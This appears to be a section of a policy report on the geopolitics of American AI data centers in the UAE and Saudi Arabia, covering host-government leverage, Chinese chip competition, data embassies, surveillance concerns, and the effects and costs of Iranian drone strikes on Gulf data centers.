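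## What leverage the host governments gain

A host government controls an AI campus's power supply, the border and the courts, so it can exploit the campus without smugglers or spies. In a dispute over arms sales or Iran, it could pressure the American companies on the site as a way to win a concession from Washington. Washington and the companies could apply pressure in return, because the campus depends on American chips, software and models.

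### What the host can do

Cutting the power would be the host government's fastest way to apply pressure. A state utility can disconnect a data center campus in seconds, and backup generators would last only until their fuel ran out.

A host government could take the milder step of raising the price of power. The tenant would probably pay, because its chips are already there and electricity is a small cost relative to revenue. A 1 GW site uses about $420 million of electricity a year at the Saudi cloud tariff, so doubling the price would add $420 million. At the rate OpenAI agreed to pay Oracle, the same site would earn about $13 billion a year.

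The government could also refuse visas to the American engineers who run the servers. The operator would then have to close the site or hand it to local staff, which would remove one of the main protections against theft of the models.

Host governments could also demand data. In 2010 the UAE threatened to suspend BlackBerry's email and messaging because its authorities couldn't read the encrypted traffic. It dropped the threat days before the deadline, saying the service now met its rules, but the terms never became public. A similar demand to OpenAI could cover users in many countries if OpenAI served them from Abu Dhabi.

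Finally, the government could seize the site. The IT equipment in the finished Stargate UAE will be worth roughly $26 billion, and the chips would still run other models if OpenAI withheld its own. If G42 already owns the chips, the government would only have to evict the tenant.

Seizure would be a drastic step, and quieter pressure is more likely. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that a host can tax the operator, require local partners, make companies keep data in the country, and push them to share know-how. They add that a government can negotiate more easily with a company that has invested in the country than with one serving it from abroad.

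### What Washington and the companies can withhold

OpenAI could respond within minutes by refusing to send decryption keys for its models. Some of the effects would fall on Abu Dhabi's own government. Its TAMM platform, which handles health services, licences and car registrations, is a collaboration between G42, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, by Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin.

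Cutting off spare parts and software updates would take longer to hurt the site. If 5 percent of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, it would still have 90 percent of its capacity after two years. Failures in cooling or networking equipment could idle more chips, since one broken part can stop a whole rack.

A ban on new chips would be the slowest measure to take effect and probably the most damaging. The computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that pace continued, a site that matched the largest today but got no more chips would have less than a tenth of the largest site's capacity in two years. It could still run useful models, but it could not compete for frontier work.

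In *Silicon Statecraft* (War on the Rocks, 2025), US Army veteran Kody McKinley argued that access to models, the location of data and administrator privileges all give Washington influence after the hardware arrives. He wanted contracts with "snapbacks" that would automatically reduce a site's computing quota if a banned supplier or person gained access, and restore it once someone had verified the fix. He also warned that compliance that looks strict on paper can fail in practice.

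His proposal depends on licence conditions that no longer apply to G42, so any snapback would now have to be written into G42's private contracts with American companies. Washington can still end G42's approval and stop future deliveries.

A foreign mining company has the most bargaining power before it builds a mine, because the host government wants the investment. Once the mine is built, the company can't move it, and the host can demand better terms. Political economists call this the obsolescing bargain. AI campuses differ because their chips, which are their most valuable part, need replacing about every four years, so the host soon needs the foreign supplier again. The host's leverage is greatest just after a large delivery and declines as the chips age.

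### Closing a 1 GW site

Suppose the Emirati government shut the finished Stargate UAE during a dispute. How much each side lost would depend on who owned the chips.

If G42 owned the chips and rented them to OpenAI at the Oracle rate, it would lose about $1.1 billion a month, assuming the contract let OpenAI stop paying. If an American company owned the chips and rented only the building, the host's side would lose about $185 million a month in rent and electricity sales. The American owner would lose about $540 million a month as its idle chips aged, plus whatever it would have earned from them.

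Emirati ownership gives the host more control over the site, which worries critics, but it also makes a shutdown about six times as expensive for the host.

The loss would affect OpenAI first. It would have to move its users to other data centers within hours, and if those were full, it would have to slow the service, limit use or pause training. Companies and governments will spend enough on data centers this year to build 1 GW every 16 days, but other customers have already claimed most of that capacity. OpenAI could outbid some of those customers. Building a new American site would take about two years.

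The host's losses would build up more slowly and last longer. After a year G42 would have lost $13 billion in rent and a quarter of the chips' useful life. If Washington also stopped new deliveries, most of the remaining 4 GW of the campus would probably never open, and other foreign companies would hesitate to put chips in the country.

A host government could use the threat of a shutdown to win a quick concession, but it would do badly in a long dispute. The threat is most believable when American data centers are full and the host thinks the US government will give in within weeks.

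### Is compute the new oil?

In May 2025, just before Trump's Gulf tour, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) argued in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* that the United States was about to repeat its dependence on Gulf oil. They wrote that the need for oil had distorted American foreign policy for half a century and made presidents cater to dictators. They argued that running the most advanced AI systems in the Gulf could create a new dependence that would last as long and do as much damage.

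They would have let American companies build some data centers with partners such as G42, but kept the largest and most advanced operations out of the Gulf. Emirati companies would have received only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. In return, the Gulf states would have had to stop investing in Chinese AI and chipmaking, pass their own export control laws, and let Americans check how the chips were used. The July 2026 rule requires much less, since it sets no limit on the number of chips.

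CSIS, a think tank, calls the relationship "asymmetric interdependence". The United States relies on the Gulf to expand AI quickly, while the Gulf states need American technology to diversify away from oil. CSIS sees parallels between compute and oil, including huge upfront investments and both civilian and military uses. But no country can capture the supply of compute at any single point, because it depends on chips, software, energy and data centers that different countries control. A host therefore has less power than an oil exporter and can use it only under certain conditions.

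The largest new sites are still opening in the United States, so CSIS overstates the Gulf states' role when it calls them "increasingly indispensable" to the growth of AI.

Withholding computing costs a host government more than withholding oil, because oil left in the ground can still be sold next year, while a closed data center's chips lose value every day. But customers can't store computing for an emergency, as governments can with oil, so a company that loses a data center has to find another one with room.

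#### How large a share the Gulf would hold

Epoch AI expects AI data centers worldwide to need just over 100 GW by 2030. The table compares the Gulf's plans with that total and with the roughly 23 GW a year that this year's spending would buy.

| What the Gulf finishes by 2030 | Capacity | Share of world AI capacity | Time the world needs to build as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sites now under construction | 0.55 GW | 0.5% | 9 days |
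| Stargate UAE and Humain's goal for 2030 | 4 GW | 4% | 2 months |
| Every announced campus | 11 GW | 11% | 6 months |

The Middle East Institute, which favors a large buildout, gives a similar range. It thinks the six Gulf monarchies could receive 5 to 10 percent of the world's new AI chips over the next decade. Several projects are running late, so even 4 percent in 2030 looks optimistic.

These shares measure how much computing a host could interrupt, which is more than it could use itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a cluster's location doesn't necessarily show who uses it, because many customers connect remotely.

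Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that even a single-digit share of the world's AI computing supply would give a country or bloc something like the power of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, if it could credibly take that share offline. Oil's history gives the claim some support. In 1973, Arab producers cut world oil output by about 7 percent, and the price roughly quadrupled within months. Drivers and factories had few quick ways to use less oil, though, while AI companies can postpone training runs or move users to smaller models.

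A host government's share of the world's AI computing gives it leverage when customers can't replace that share from spare capacity within a few weeks. If 5 percent of the world's AI chips were idle, companies could absorb the loss of 4 GW but not 11 GW. The 11 GW is also split between two governments that compete for the same customers, and they would have to act together to withhold all of it.

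A single company could be vulnerable long before the whole industry is. A gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would be 1 percent of world capacity in 2030, but 18 percent of OpenAI's if the company relied only on that site and its 4.5 GW from Oracle. OpenAI has other suppliers, so its real exposure is smaller. Still, the share of each company's capacity located in the Gulf would be a better measure of US dependence than the Gulf's share of world capacity.

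### Would China fill the gap?

Supporters of Gulf hosting think the Gulf states depend on the US more than the US depends on them. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute makes the best-known case for this view. In *Why the US should build data centers in Dubai and Riyadh* (2025), he warned that turning away willing partners would create a vacuum "that China will be quick to fill". In *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (2026), he adds that AI deals tie the Gulf states more firmly to American technology and bring their money into American AI. Without Washington, he writes, they could pursue their plans through Beijing, though the route would be longer and more complex.

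Vice President JD Vance said in Paris in 2025 that the United States wanted to be the "partner of choice" for countries adopting AI. That July, the administration's AI Action Plan called for exporting American AI technology, from chips to models.

The claim that hosting creates dependence on the United States is well supported. The Atlantic Council's *American AI leadership can open a new chapter for Middle East integration* stresses that both countries are building on American chips and cloud services. Responsible Statecraft, which is much more critical of these deals, agrees that Gulf states gave up a useful hedge when they dropped Chinese suppliers at Washington's request.

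Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy doubt that G42's break with China went very deep. They note that Beijing usually reacts when foreign customers reject Chinese technology, but didn't protest when G42 cut ties with Huawei.

#### China's supply of chips

China can fill the gap only if it has chips to send. Huawei, its leading AI chipmaker, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI's full report puts Huawei's output at 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, against 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia. The main obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. China still makes little of it, and American controls limit what it can buy. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei to persist until at least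 2030.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Cottier and Bye examined one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much heat each building could remove, and from that how much power its computers could use. Blurred fan blades and a plume of water vapor showed which buildings were running. They also worked out which Huawei chips had been on sale about four months before each building opened.

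The result was 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee. The 90 percent range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top is far below Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the computers at Horinger use 170 MW and projects 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

Stargate UAE's first 200 MW will have three times Horinger's present capacity. Filling it with Huawei's chips would take nearly 30 percent of the company's 2026 output. Stargate UAE's later chips will be more powerful, so the full gigawatt is due to hold about 2 million H100-equivalents. At its 2026 rate of 880,000 a year, Huawei would need more than two years to produce that many. The Huawei version would also use more than twice as much electricity for the same computing. The Gulf might be able to supply that electricity,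 but Huawei would have to abandon its Chinese customers to provide the chips.

Huawei has shelved its overseas AI chip rollout because Chinese demand exceeds supply, Shilov reported in September in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026). Part of that demand comes from DeepSeek, which reportedly wants at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips for a single site, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026), also from September. That is about half of all those Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

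The Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a 1 GW data center that uses only Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*, though only part of it is switched on. At Horinger's efficiency, filling it with chips would take more than half of Huawei's 2026 output. The site shows that China can build at home on the scale of Stargate UAE, but it leaves fewer chips for Abu Dhabi.

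American export policy could also change how much leverage the host governments have. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. China might then have enough to build data centers abroad that compete with American ones.

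China can already compete for smaller projects. Huawei opened a data center in Riyadh in 2023, and Malaysia has deployed Huawei's AI servers for national use. A ministry that wants a few hundred chips and a free Chinese model doesn't need Nvidia. Joshua Yaphe, a former State Department analyst, concludes in *Building an AI Alliance in the Middle East* that there may be no American strategy that can push China out of the region entirely while China offers such models and services.

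But China couldn't replace Nvidia at the Gulf's largest campuses for several years. The Middle East Institute concedes that the United States is for now the only country able to support gigawatt-scale AI sites in the region. If the United States refused to supply chips today, it would mainly delay those campuses rather than push them to China. Washington could also ask for stricter terms than it has, because the Gulf states can't get that many chips anywhere else.

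### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data center in one country that operates under the laws of another. It is meant to protect a foreign user from the host's courts and police, much as an embassy protects diplomats. Estonia and Luxembourg made the first such agreement in 2017, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. Estonia keeps copies of important state records in Luxembourg so that its government can keep working if it loses access to its servers at home.

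Saudi Arabia wants to offer something much broader. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025, which proposes three arrangements:

- **Private hubs** would hold a foreign entity's own data and systems under foreign law. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes these as the data embassies proper.
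- **Extended hubs** would let outside companies operate the site, with oversight shared between the two countries.
- **Virtual hubs** would let approved Saudi providers host foreign customers under the law of each customer's home country, according to TransPerfect Legal's *Saudi Arabia's Global AI Hub Law*.

A company couldn't claim this status by itself, because its government would first need an agreement with the kingdom. If that agreement ended, the foreign country would have 120 days to retrieve its data, EnterpriseAM reported.

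That would be enough time to copy a model, but not nearly enough to replace a gigawatt of computing. A data embassy could give OpenAI a legal reason to refuse a Saudi demand for user records, and it would make a violation a dispute between governments, but it couldn't guarantee the electricity supply. If relations were bad enough for the host to seize a data center, it might also ignore the data embassy agreement.

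Computer Weekly reported in May 2025 that some analysts expected the Saudi law to help the country obtain chips that Washington had restricted. The law might reassure American officials reviewing licence applications. But US export rules depend on where a chip goes and who receives it, so the law can't remove the need for US permission.

The draft was still under review in June 2026, according to Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026). CSIS describes the Emirati version as a proposal too. No American AI data center in the Gulf is known to have embassy status.

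### Surveillance

Both Gulf governments punish political dissent severely, and critics fear that American chips will help them detect it. Abu Dhabi's Falcon Eye and Dubai's Oyoon systems already connect police to thousands of cameras and use AI to recognize faces and interpret behavior, according to CSIS. Police use them for purposes ranging from traffic offenses to national security. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy add that both countries have spied on American citizens, and that advanced AI could greatly strengthen their surveillance and hacking.

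Language models could extend surveillance from faces to conversations. Suppose each of the UAE's 11 million residents wrote or spoke 10,000 words a day, and one H100 running a small model could read 5,000 words a second. About 250 H100s, equivalent to 0.1% of the computing power in Stargate UAE's first phase, could then read all of it.

The government would still need access to all those conversations, but it wouldn't need a gigawatt campus. Keeping the campuses small would do little to prevent surveillance. Rules about who may use the chips and models, and for what, would matter more, but the July 2026 rule includes Emirati government agencies among its approved recipients, which presumably covers the police. Older chips and free models may also be good enough for surveillance, which would limit what any American rule could achieve.

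McKinley suggested making financing and cloud credits conditional on human rights audits with published summaries. He argued that this would serve American influence as well as residents, because evidence of repression would lead Congress to demand a cutoff. That is a serious risk for an AI company in Abu Dhabi, which could lose its site because of repression the host government carried out using other computers.

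A host can also influence what a model tells people. The Atlantic Council expects the Emirati campus to deploy a regional version of ChatGPT across government. Adapting a model to Arabic and local services is reasonable, but the same process could make it avoid criticizing the ruling families. Outsiders could test for this fairly easily by asking the regional and ordinary versions the same questions.

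### A coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues would rather spread AI data centers among the United States and other democracies. They propose a loose network without a formal organization. Canada could contribute hydropower, northern Europe wind power and a cool climate, and Australia solar power. The United States, its allies and India together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone.

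Governments in the coalition would review each other's AI investments quickly, work together on scarce supplies such as critical minerals, and agree on common security and testing rules. The United States could also give members easier access to chips, as the Diffusion Rule did, but on terms negotiated with them. The paper would still have American companies build in the Gulf, so it disagrees with Soliman largely about how much they should build there.

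The coalition would reduce the leverage of any single host. If 10 GW were spread evenly over five countries, a dispute with one would put 2 GW at risk instead of all 10. Companies in a democracy can also usually challenge a seizure or a demand for data in an independent court.

The main weakness of building in other countries instead of the Gulf is speed. By the paper's estimates, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Germany would take 12 to 20 months longer than the UAE to get a site running. The paper also finds that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appear to have less computing power than the Amazon-Anthropic site in Indiana. Finland, Canada and India look more promising, but they would have to approve far more construction than they do now, and their voters may come to dislike data centers as much as Americans do.

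Democracies also use the leverage they have. A European government could tax a data center, restrict what its models do, or limit its electricity in a cold winter. American companies might find these measures more predictable than a ruling family's decisions, but they would still cost the companies money.

Building in allied countries wouldn't keep the Gulf states out either. France and the UAE are already planning a joint AI data center costing more than $30 billion, with money from the Emirati investment firm MGX. The site would be under French law and on the French grid, so the UAE couldn't switch it off, but as an investor it could still have a say in who uses the site.

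## Iranian attacks and the cost of protecting data centers

A hostile neighbor can knock out an American data center abroad even if the host government keeps its promises to the tenants. The war with Iran began on February 28, 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other top officials, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces, and hit Amazon facilities on the second day.

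### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE, and another exploded near a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware reported in *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* that the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider. Several large Emirati banks, two payment companies and the delivery app Careem had disruptions.

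AWS described damage to the buildings and their power supply, plus water damage from firefighting. Two days later it said recovery in the UAE was progressing (Chan, *Iran's revenge*, 2026). But drones disrupted the Bahrain site again later in March (Capacity, *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity*, 2026), and in April AWS lost a second part of its Bahrain operation, which took the whole country's service offline. On April 30 the company said repairs would take several more months and that it had stopped billing customers there (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026).

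On September 15, AWS gave up trying to recover any data that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three zones in the UAE, according to Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. AWS is replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE and promised an update "in the coming months". Its next update on Bahrain is due in early 2027, so customers there will probably go most of a year without the service.

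Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS runs US military work there. AWS declined to comment. An Air Force contractor said that more sensitive government work stays in the United States, but that some contractors' data may have been at the damaged sites. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for the targeting, arguing that the government pushed companies to build in the Gulf and then used the buildings for military purposes.

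Iran's next threat suggests that military work isn't its only reason for attacking data centers, and that American companies couldn't protect a civilian campus just by keeping the Pentagon out of it.

### The threat to Stargate UAE and the unfinished war

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the video included a map of the site captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The location was not public at the time, but two people confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base. Stargate UAE had no chips running yet, so Iran evidently considers the project itself worth threatening.

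Secrecy was never going to protect a construction site of several square miles that anyone can see in satellite images.

The fighting has eased since the spring, but the war isn't over. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum meant to end it. The draft would have reopened the Strait of Hormuz and lifted the American naval blockade of Iran's ports (Deccan Chronicle, *Iran Peace Deal Looms, New Military Action Flares Near Hormuz Strait*, 2026). Within weeks they were attacking each other again, and at the end of June they agreed to stop (RFE/RL, *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*). By August two major diplomatic efforts had produced pauses but no lasting agreement (Al-Monitor, *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff*, 2026). Iran's foreign minister said in early November that indirect talks were under way through mediators (CNA, *US signals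 progress in talks with Iran to avert renewed war*, 2026).

In early December those talks were stalled, and both sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring. The American blockade had turned back or redirected 163 commercial ships, and Iran said tankers were hitting its mines in the strait, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*. On December 6 a projectile hit a tanker anchored off Khor Fakkan, on the UAE's east coast. ABC News counted six tanker incidents in three days, including this one, and British maritime authorities classed five of them as attacks.

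The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE is therefore due to open during a war, though a much quieter one than in March.

### How an attack stops the chips without hitting them

Objects struck one of the AWS sites in the UAE and started a fire, and the fire department shut off both the power and the backup generators while it fought the blaze, according to AWS's account in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The site couldn't use its backup power because running the generators would have endangered the firefighters.

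An AI campus depends on much equipment outside the computer halls, and a drone can damage most of it more easily than the chips.

**Power.** A 1 GW site gets its power through a few high-voltage lines and large transformers. Lines are fairly quick to repair, but a new large transformer can take years to arrive, so operators should keep spares. At the rate OpenAI agreed to pay Oracle, the site earns about $37 million a day. If a transformer carries a quarter of the load, a $10 million spare pays for itself by shortening an outage by about a day.

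Chillers and cooling towers usually stand outdoors or on the roof to release heat. A megawatt of chips heats a tonne of water by about 14°C a minute, so a site with ten tonnes of coolant per megawatt would have roughly ten minutes after losing its chillers before the chips had to slow down or switch off. The chips would survive but be unusable until someone restored the cooling.

The UAE suspended operations at its Shah gas field after a drone attack, according to a March 16 Reuters report cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Shah was originally designed to produce about half a billion cubic feet of usable gas a day, enough to power 3.3 GW around the clock. Losing one field wouldn't necessarily black out an AI campus, because the UAE has other gas, the Barakah nuclear reactors and a growing number of solar panels. But if the government kept the campus running, some other customer would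 get less energy. The 2019 attack on Saudi Arabia shows how much damage a few drones can do when energy passes through a small number of plants. CSIS notes that strikes on two oil processing sites disrupted nearly half of the kingdom's oil production.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the war disrupted the Emirati ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which handle materials for data center construction. The chips are easy to fly in. The roughly 100,000 chips for Stargate UAE's first phase fill about 1,400 racks, which weigh some 2,000 tonnes in total, or about 20 loads for a large cargo plane. Transformers, chillers and steel usually come by sea. Ships can avoid Hormuz by unloading at Fujairah or Khor Fakkan, and trucks can carry the cargo on to Abu Dhabi, but the December tanker attack happened on that coast.

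In 2024, damage to four undersea cables in the Red Sea disrupted about a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Yemen's Houthis, who are allied with Iran, denied cutting them. CSIS counts the narrow strait off Yemen among the weak points of Gulf computing. Cable damage would affect a chatbot much less than video or large file transfers. A million people reading answers at the same time need only about 4 gigabits per second, and one modern cable could easily carry ten times that. A training run could continue with no outside connection, as long as the engineers were on site.

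Attackers can also shut down a campus by frightening away its staff. A G42 executive told Semafor in May that the conflict was deterring skilled workers from coming to the UAE. Developers can offer hazard pay or let people work remotely, but they still need workers on site for repairs such as replacing a failed pump.

### Why nearby backups failed

AWS divides each region into at least three zones. Every zone has its own buildings, power and cooling, so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others running. Chan reports that the zones in a region are within 100 km of each other because customers want to copy data between them almost instantly.

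This works well when failures are unrelated. If each zone had a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day, any particular pair would fail together on one day in 10,000. An attacker who can reach one zone can probably reach the next, so multiplying the odds gives a false sense of safety. The March 1 strikes disabled two of the three Emirati zones. In Bahrain, AWS conceded that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*. ("AZ" stands for availability zone.)

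Heise's *After drone attack* reported that some programs in the UAE were still running normally two months after the strikes. AWS said most customers restarted in other parts of the world from backups or from data they could still copy, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). The customers who lost data permanently had kept it only in Bahrain or in the one unrecoverable Emirati zone, and AWS has not said how many there were.

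An AI company could save its data more easily than a bank could, because a model's weights fit in a few terabytes and OpenAI will presumably keep copies in the United States. But its chips would be hard to replace, because they are much scarcer than the ordinary servers that most AWS customers needed.

#### Was Amazon unlucky?

Stargate UAE, a campus bigger than all the UAE's existing data centers combined and next to an American air base, has more in common with Amazon's Gulf sites than with the average data center in the region. Amazon has six or more zones in the UAE and Bahrain, and the March strikes and their aftermath disabled four of them within two months. Latitude Media pointed out that the strikes affected only three of the Gulf's 233 operating data centers, or 1.3 percent, but that figure understates the danger to Stargate UAE because most of the 233 are small and few belong to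 an American company that Iran associates with the US military.

### The new plan for the UAE campus

Emirati officials began to rethink the campus soon after the first attacks. Six people described the changes to Reuters, which published them in September. The original 10-square-mile campus will probably become a network of data centers across the country. The first phase will continue near Al Dhafra with added protection against attack from the air. According to The Straits Times, officials are considering several measures for the rest:

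- building some data centers underground, and putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north and northeast;
- interceptors for drones and missiles, and equipment to jam their guidance;
- blast-resistant concrete;
- extra backup power and cooling.

Reuters couldn't find out how close the officials were to a final plan or how it would affect the cost and schedule. G42 replied that work on the campus was "progressing as planned" and that it continuously reviews the details for security. Both accounts can be true, because the first buildings were well advanced and the changes mostly affect 4 GW on which work hasn't started.

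Burying the computers would protect the most expensive part of the site. It would do less to keep them running, because a gigawatt of chips gives off a gigawatt of heat that has to be released at the surface. The chillers, power lines and substations would remain exposed, so an attack might shut down an underground data center for months without damaging the chips. For an owner with $30 billion of chips, that is still far better than losing them. Another drawback is that the mountains are closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is.

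#### What dispersal costs a training cluster

Splitting the campus would hardly affect inference, but the chips on a training job have to keep exchanging results.

Suppose five sites of about 1 GW train a model with a trillion parameters together. Each site works on different data, and after every round the sites exchange their proposed changes to the model. At two bytes per parameter, the changes come to 2 terabytes, and with an efficient method each site sends about 3.2 terabytes per round. To send that in ten seconds, a site needs a connection of about 2.6 terabits per second. One pair of optical fibers can carry several times as much. A distance of 200 km adds little delay, since a signal makes the round trip in 2 milliseconds. Google used this approach in 2023, when it trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centers.

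Training spread across several sites would need multiple fiber routes that don't share a trench, because attackers could cut the cables between the sites. If one site failed, the others could resume from the last saved copy of the model with four fifths of the computing. On a single campus, the same attack might stop the whole run.

Construction is probably the larger expense, since each location needs its own land, substations, guards and spare equipment. At the price of Humain's grid connections in Saudi Arabia, connecting the remaining 4 GW would cost about $1.5 billion, so even paying that twice would add less than 1 percent to the total cost of the sites. A delay would cost more. In the Carnegie model, each month of a short delay costs a 100 MW site about $59 million, or $2.4 billion for 4 GW. If the redesign takes six months longer than the original plan, the lost time will cost much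 more than the extra substations.

Dispersal also makes air defense harder. Defenders can concentrate their interceptors around a single campus, but with five sites they need five sets or must accept thinner cover. Spreading out limits what one missile can destroy, but all five sites would still be exposed to the same war. Iran hit two of Amazon's zones on the same day, although they were separate buildings. Only capacity outside the country protects a service against a long campaign.

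### Saudi Arabia's plans

Saudi Arabia is also going ahead. The Saudi and UAE governments want new industries that reduce their dependence on oil and gas, according to RYT9's September Thai-language report, *UAE and Saudi Arabia push ahead with AI data centers*. Humain has an advantage because its sites were never all on one campus.

The Saudi sites differ a good deal in their exposure to attack. Dammam is on the Gulf coast, about 50 km from Bahrain's capital. Riyadh is several hundred kilometers inland, which gives air defenses hours of warning against slow drones but only minutes against ballistic missiles. Oxagon, on the Red Sea, is the farthest from Iran but within range of the Houthis, who were fighting Saudi-backed forces in Yemen in December. Saudi Arabia could move its most valuable work inland if the war got worse, while the UAE has much less room to do so.

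Private investors have mostly stayed so far. A week after the strikes on Amazon, the Canadian investment firm Brookfield confirmed a $20 billion AI partnership with Qatar's sovereign fund, Latitude Media reports. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026), an article in an Abu Dhabi newspaper, quotes a speaker at a June forum who said that big companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf. That fits what companies have done, but a company with a half-finished building has good reasons to finish it. A large new contract with a foreign tenant that could easily go elsewhere would be a better sign of confidence.

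### What the risk costs

President Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff said in March that the region now carries a "risk premium", because someone might blow up what investors build there. The cost of insurance is a rough measure of that premium.

Ordinary commercial policies often exclude war damage. After the fighting began, the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover, according to an estimate cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. If that price is yearly, fully insuring a $4.4 billion, 100 MW site would cost $220 million a year, more than three times its electricity bill at the American price. Full cover for a gigawatt would cost $2.2 billion a year, but it may not be available, because insurers also reduced the amounts they would cover.

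An insurer charging 5 percent a year breaks even if one site in 20 is a total loss each year. At that rate, a site would have a 19 percent chance of being a total loss over the four-year life of its chips. The real risk is probably lower, because insurers want a profit and charge extra when they can't estimate the odds. Prices set in the first weeks of a war also tend to fall.

A discount of three cents per kilowatt-hour saves the same site $26 million a year, or 0.6 percent of what it cost to build. An annual war insurance premium only slightly higher than that would cancel the savings.

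#### The Carnegie war scenarios

Phillips-Robins and colleagues adjusted their peacetime ranking for two war scenarios, and separately tested a delay with no other costs.

| Scenario | Delay | Rise in non-IT construction costs | Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital cost | UAE compared with US | UAE's rank out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | none | none | none | 3.5% higher | 1st |
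| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower | not given |
| Prolonged war | 1 year | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower | 6th |
| Delay only | 18 months | none | none | about 5% lower (estimate) | 4th |

An 18-month delay alone leaves the UAE in fourth place, while a prolonged war with a one-year delay puts it sixth because the war also raises insurance and construction costs. In the American version of the model, a one-year delay removes about 5.4 percent of a site's value and an 18-month delay about 8.8 percent. If Emirati sites lose similar amounts, the longer delay alone would leave the UAE about 5 percent behind the United States. The prolonged war takes 11.3 points off the UAE's position. The delay accounts for about half of that, and the higher insurance and construction costs account for the rest, a larger loss than another six months of delay would cause.

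The insurance assumptions look low next to the quoted price of $5 million per $100 million of coverage. At that rate, a premium of 1 percent of capital cost would cover only a fifth of the site. The scenarios make sense if prices fall as the fighting eases, or if the owner carries most of the risk. Carrying that risk is still a cost, because the owner bears any uninsured loss if a missile hits.

Neither scenario includes a strike or customers paying less for computing in a war zone. Because the model is sensitive to revenue, a 5 percent discount demanded by tenants could lower the site's value by about 8.5 percent, more than the total effect of the short war.

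The war has features of both scenarios. Stargate UAE's first phase is running only about three months late, a shorter delay than the short-war scenario assumes. But the conflict is in its tenth month with no settlement, so insurers may charge premiums closer to those in the prolonged-war scenario. With a three-month delay and the prolonged war's other costs, the UAE would be roughly 4 percent behind the United States in the model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their war estimates highly uncertain, and this one is rougher still. It suggests that the UAE can meet its construction schedule and still lose its peacetime advantage.

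Bloch of the storage company DDN told Semafor in May that building a large data center cost two to two and a half times as much as it had five months earlier. He blamed worldwide competition for resources, so builders in Texas presumably face a similar increase, and the increase shouldn't be counted as a cost of the war.

### Who defends the campuses?

Iran can attack cheaply with Shahed drones, which are commonly estimated to cost $20,000 to $50,000 each. One of the Patriot system's newest interceptors costs about $4 million, so shooting down 100 drones with 100 interceptors would cost $400 million, roughly a hundred times what Iran spent on the drones. That would still be worth it if the alternative was losing a $44 billion site. Interceptors are also scarce, because manufacturers make only hundreds of them a year and they are needed at oil terminals, airports and bases across the Gulf.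 Jamming and cheaper guns or interceptor drones can stop many Shaheds, leaving the expensive missiles for faster threats.

Nobody has announced who will pay to defend the Emirati campus. The UAE already protects its oil industry with its own American-made air defenses, so the government will probably pay most of the cost. If it doesn't pass that cost on to OpenAI and the other tenants, defense becomes another subsidy, like cheap gas. The companies could still pay indirectly, through higher rents or through the state's demands when contracts come up for renewal.

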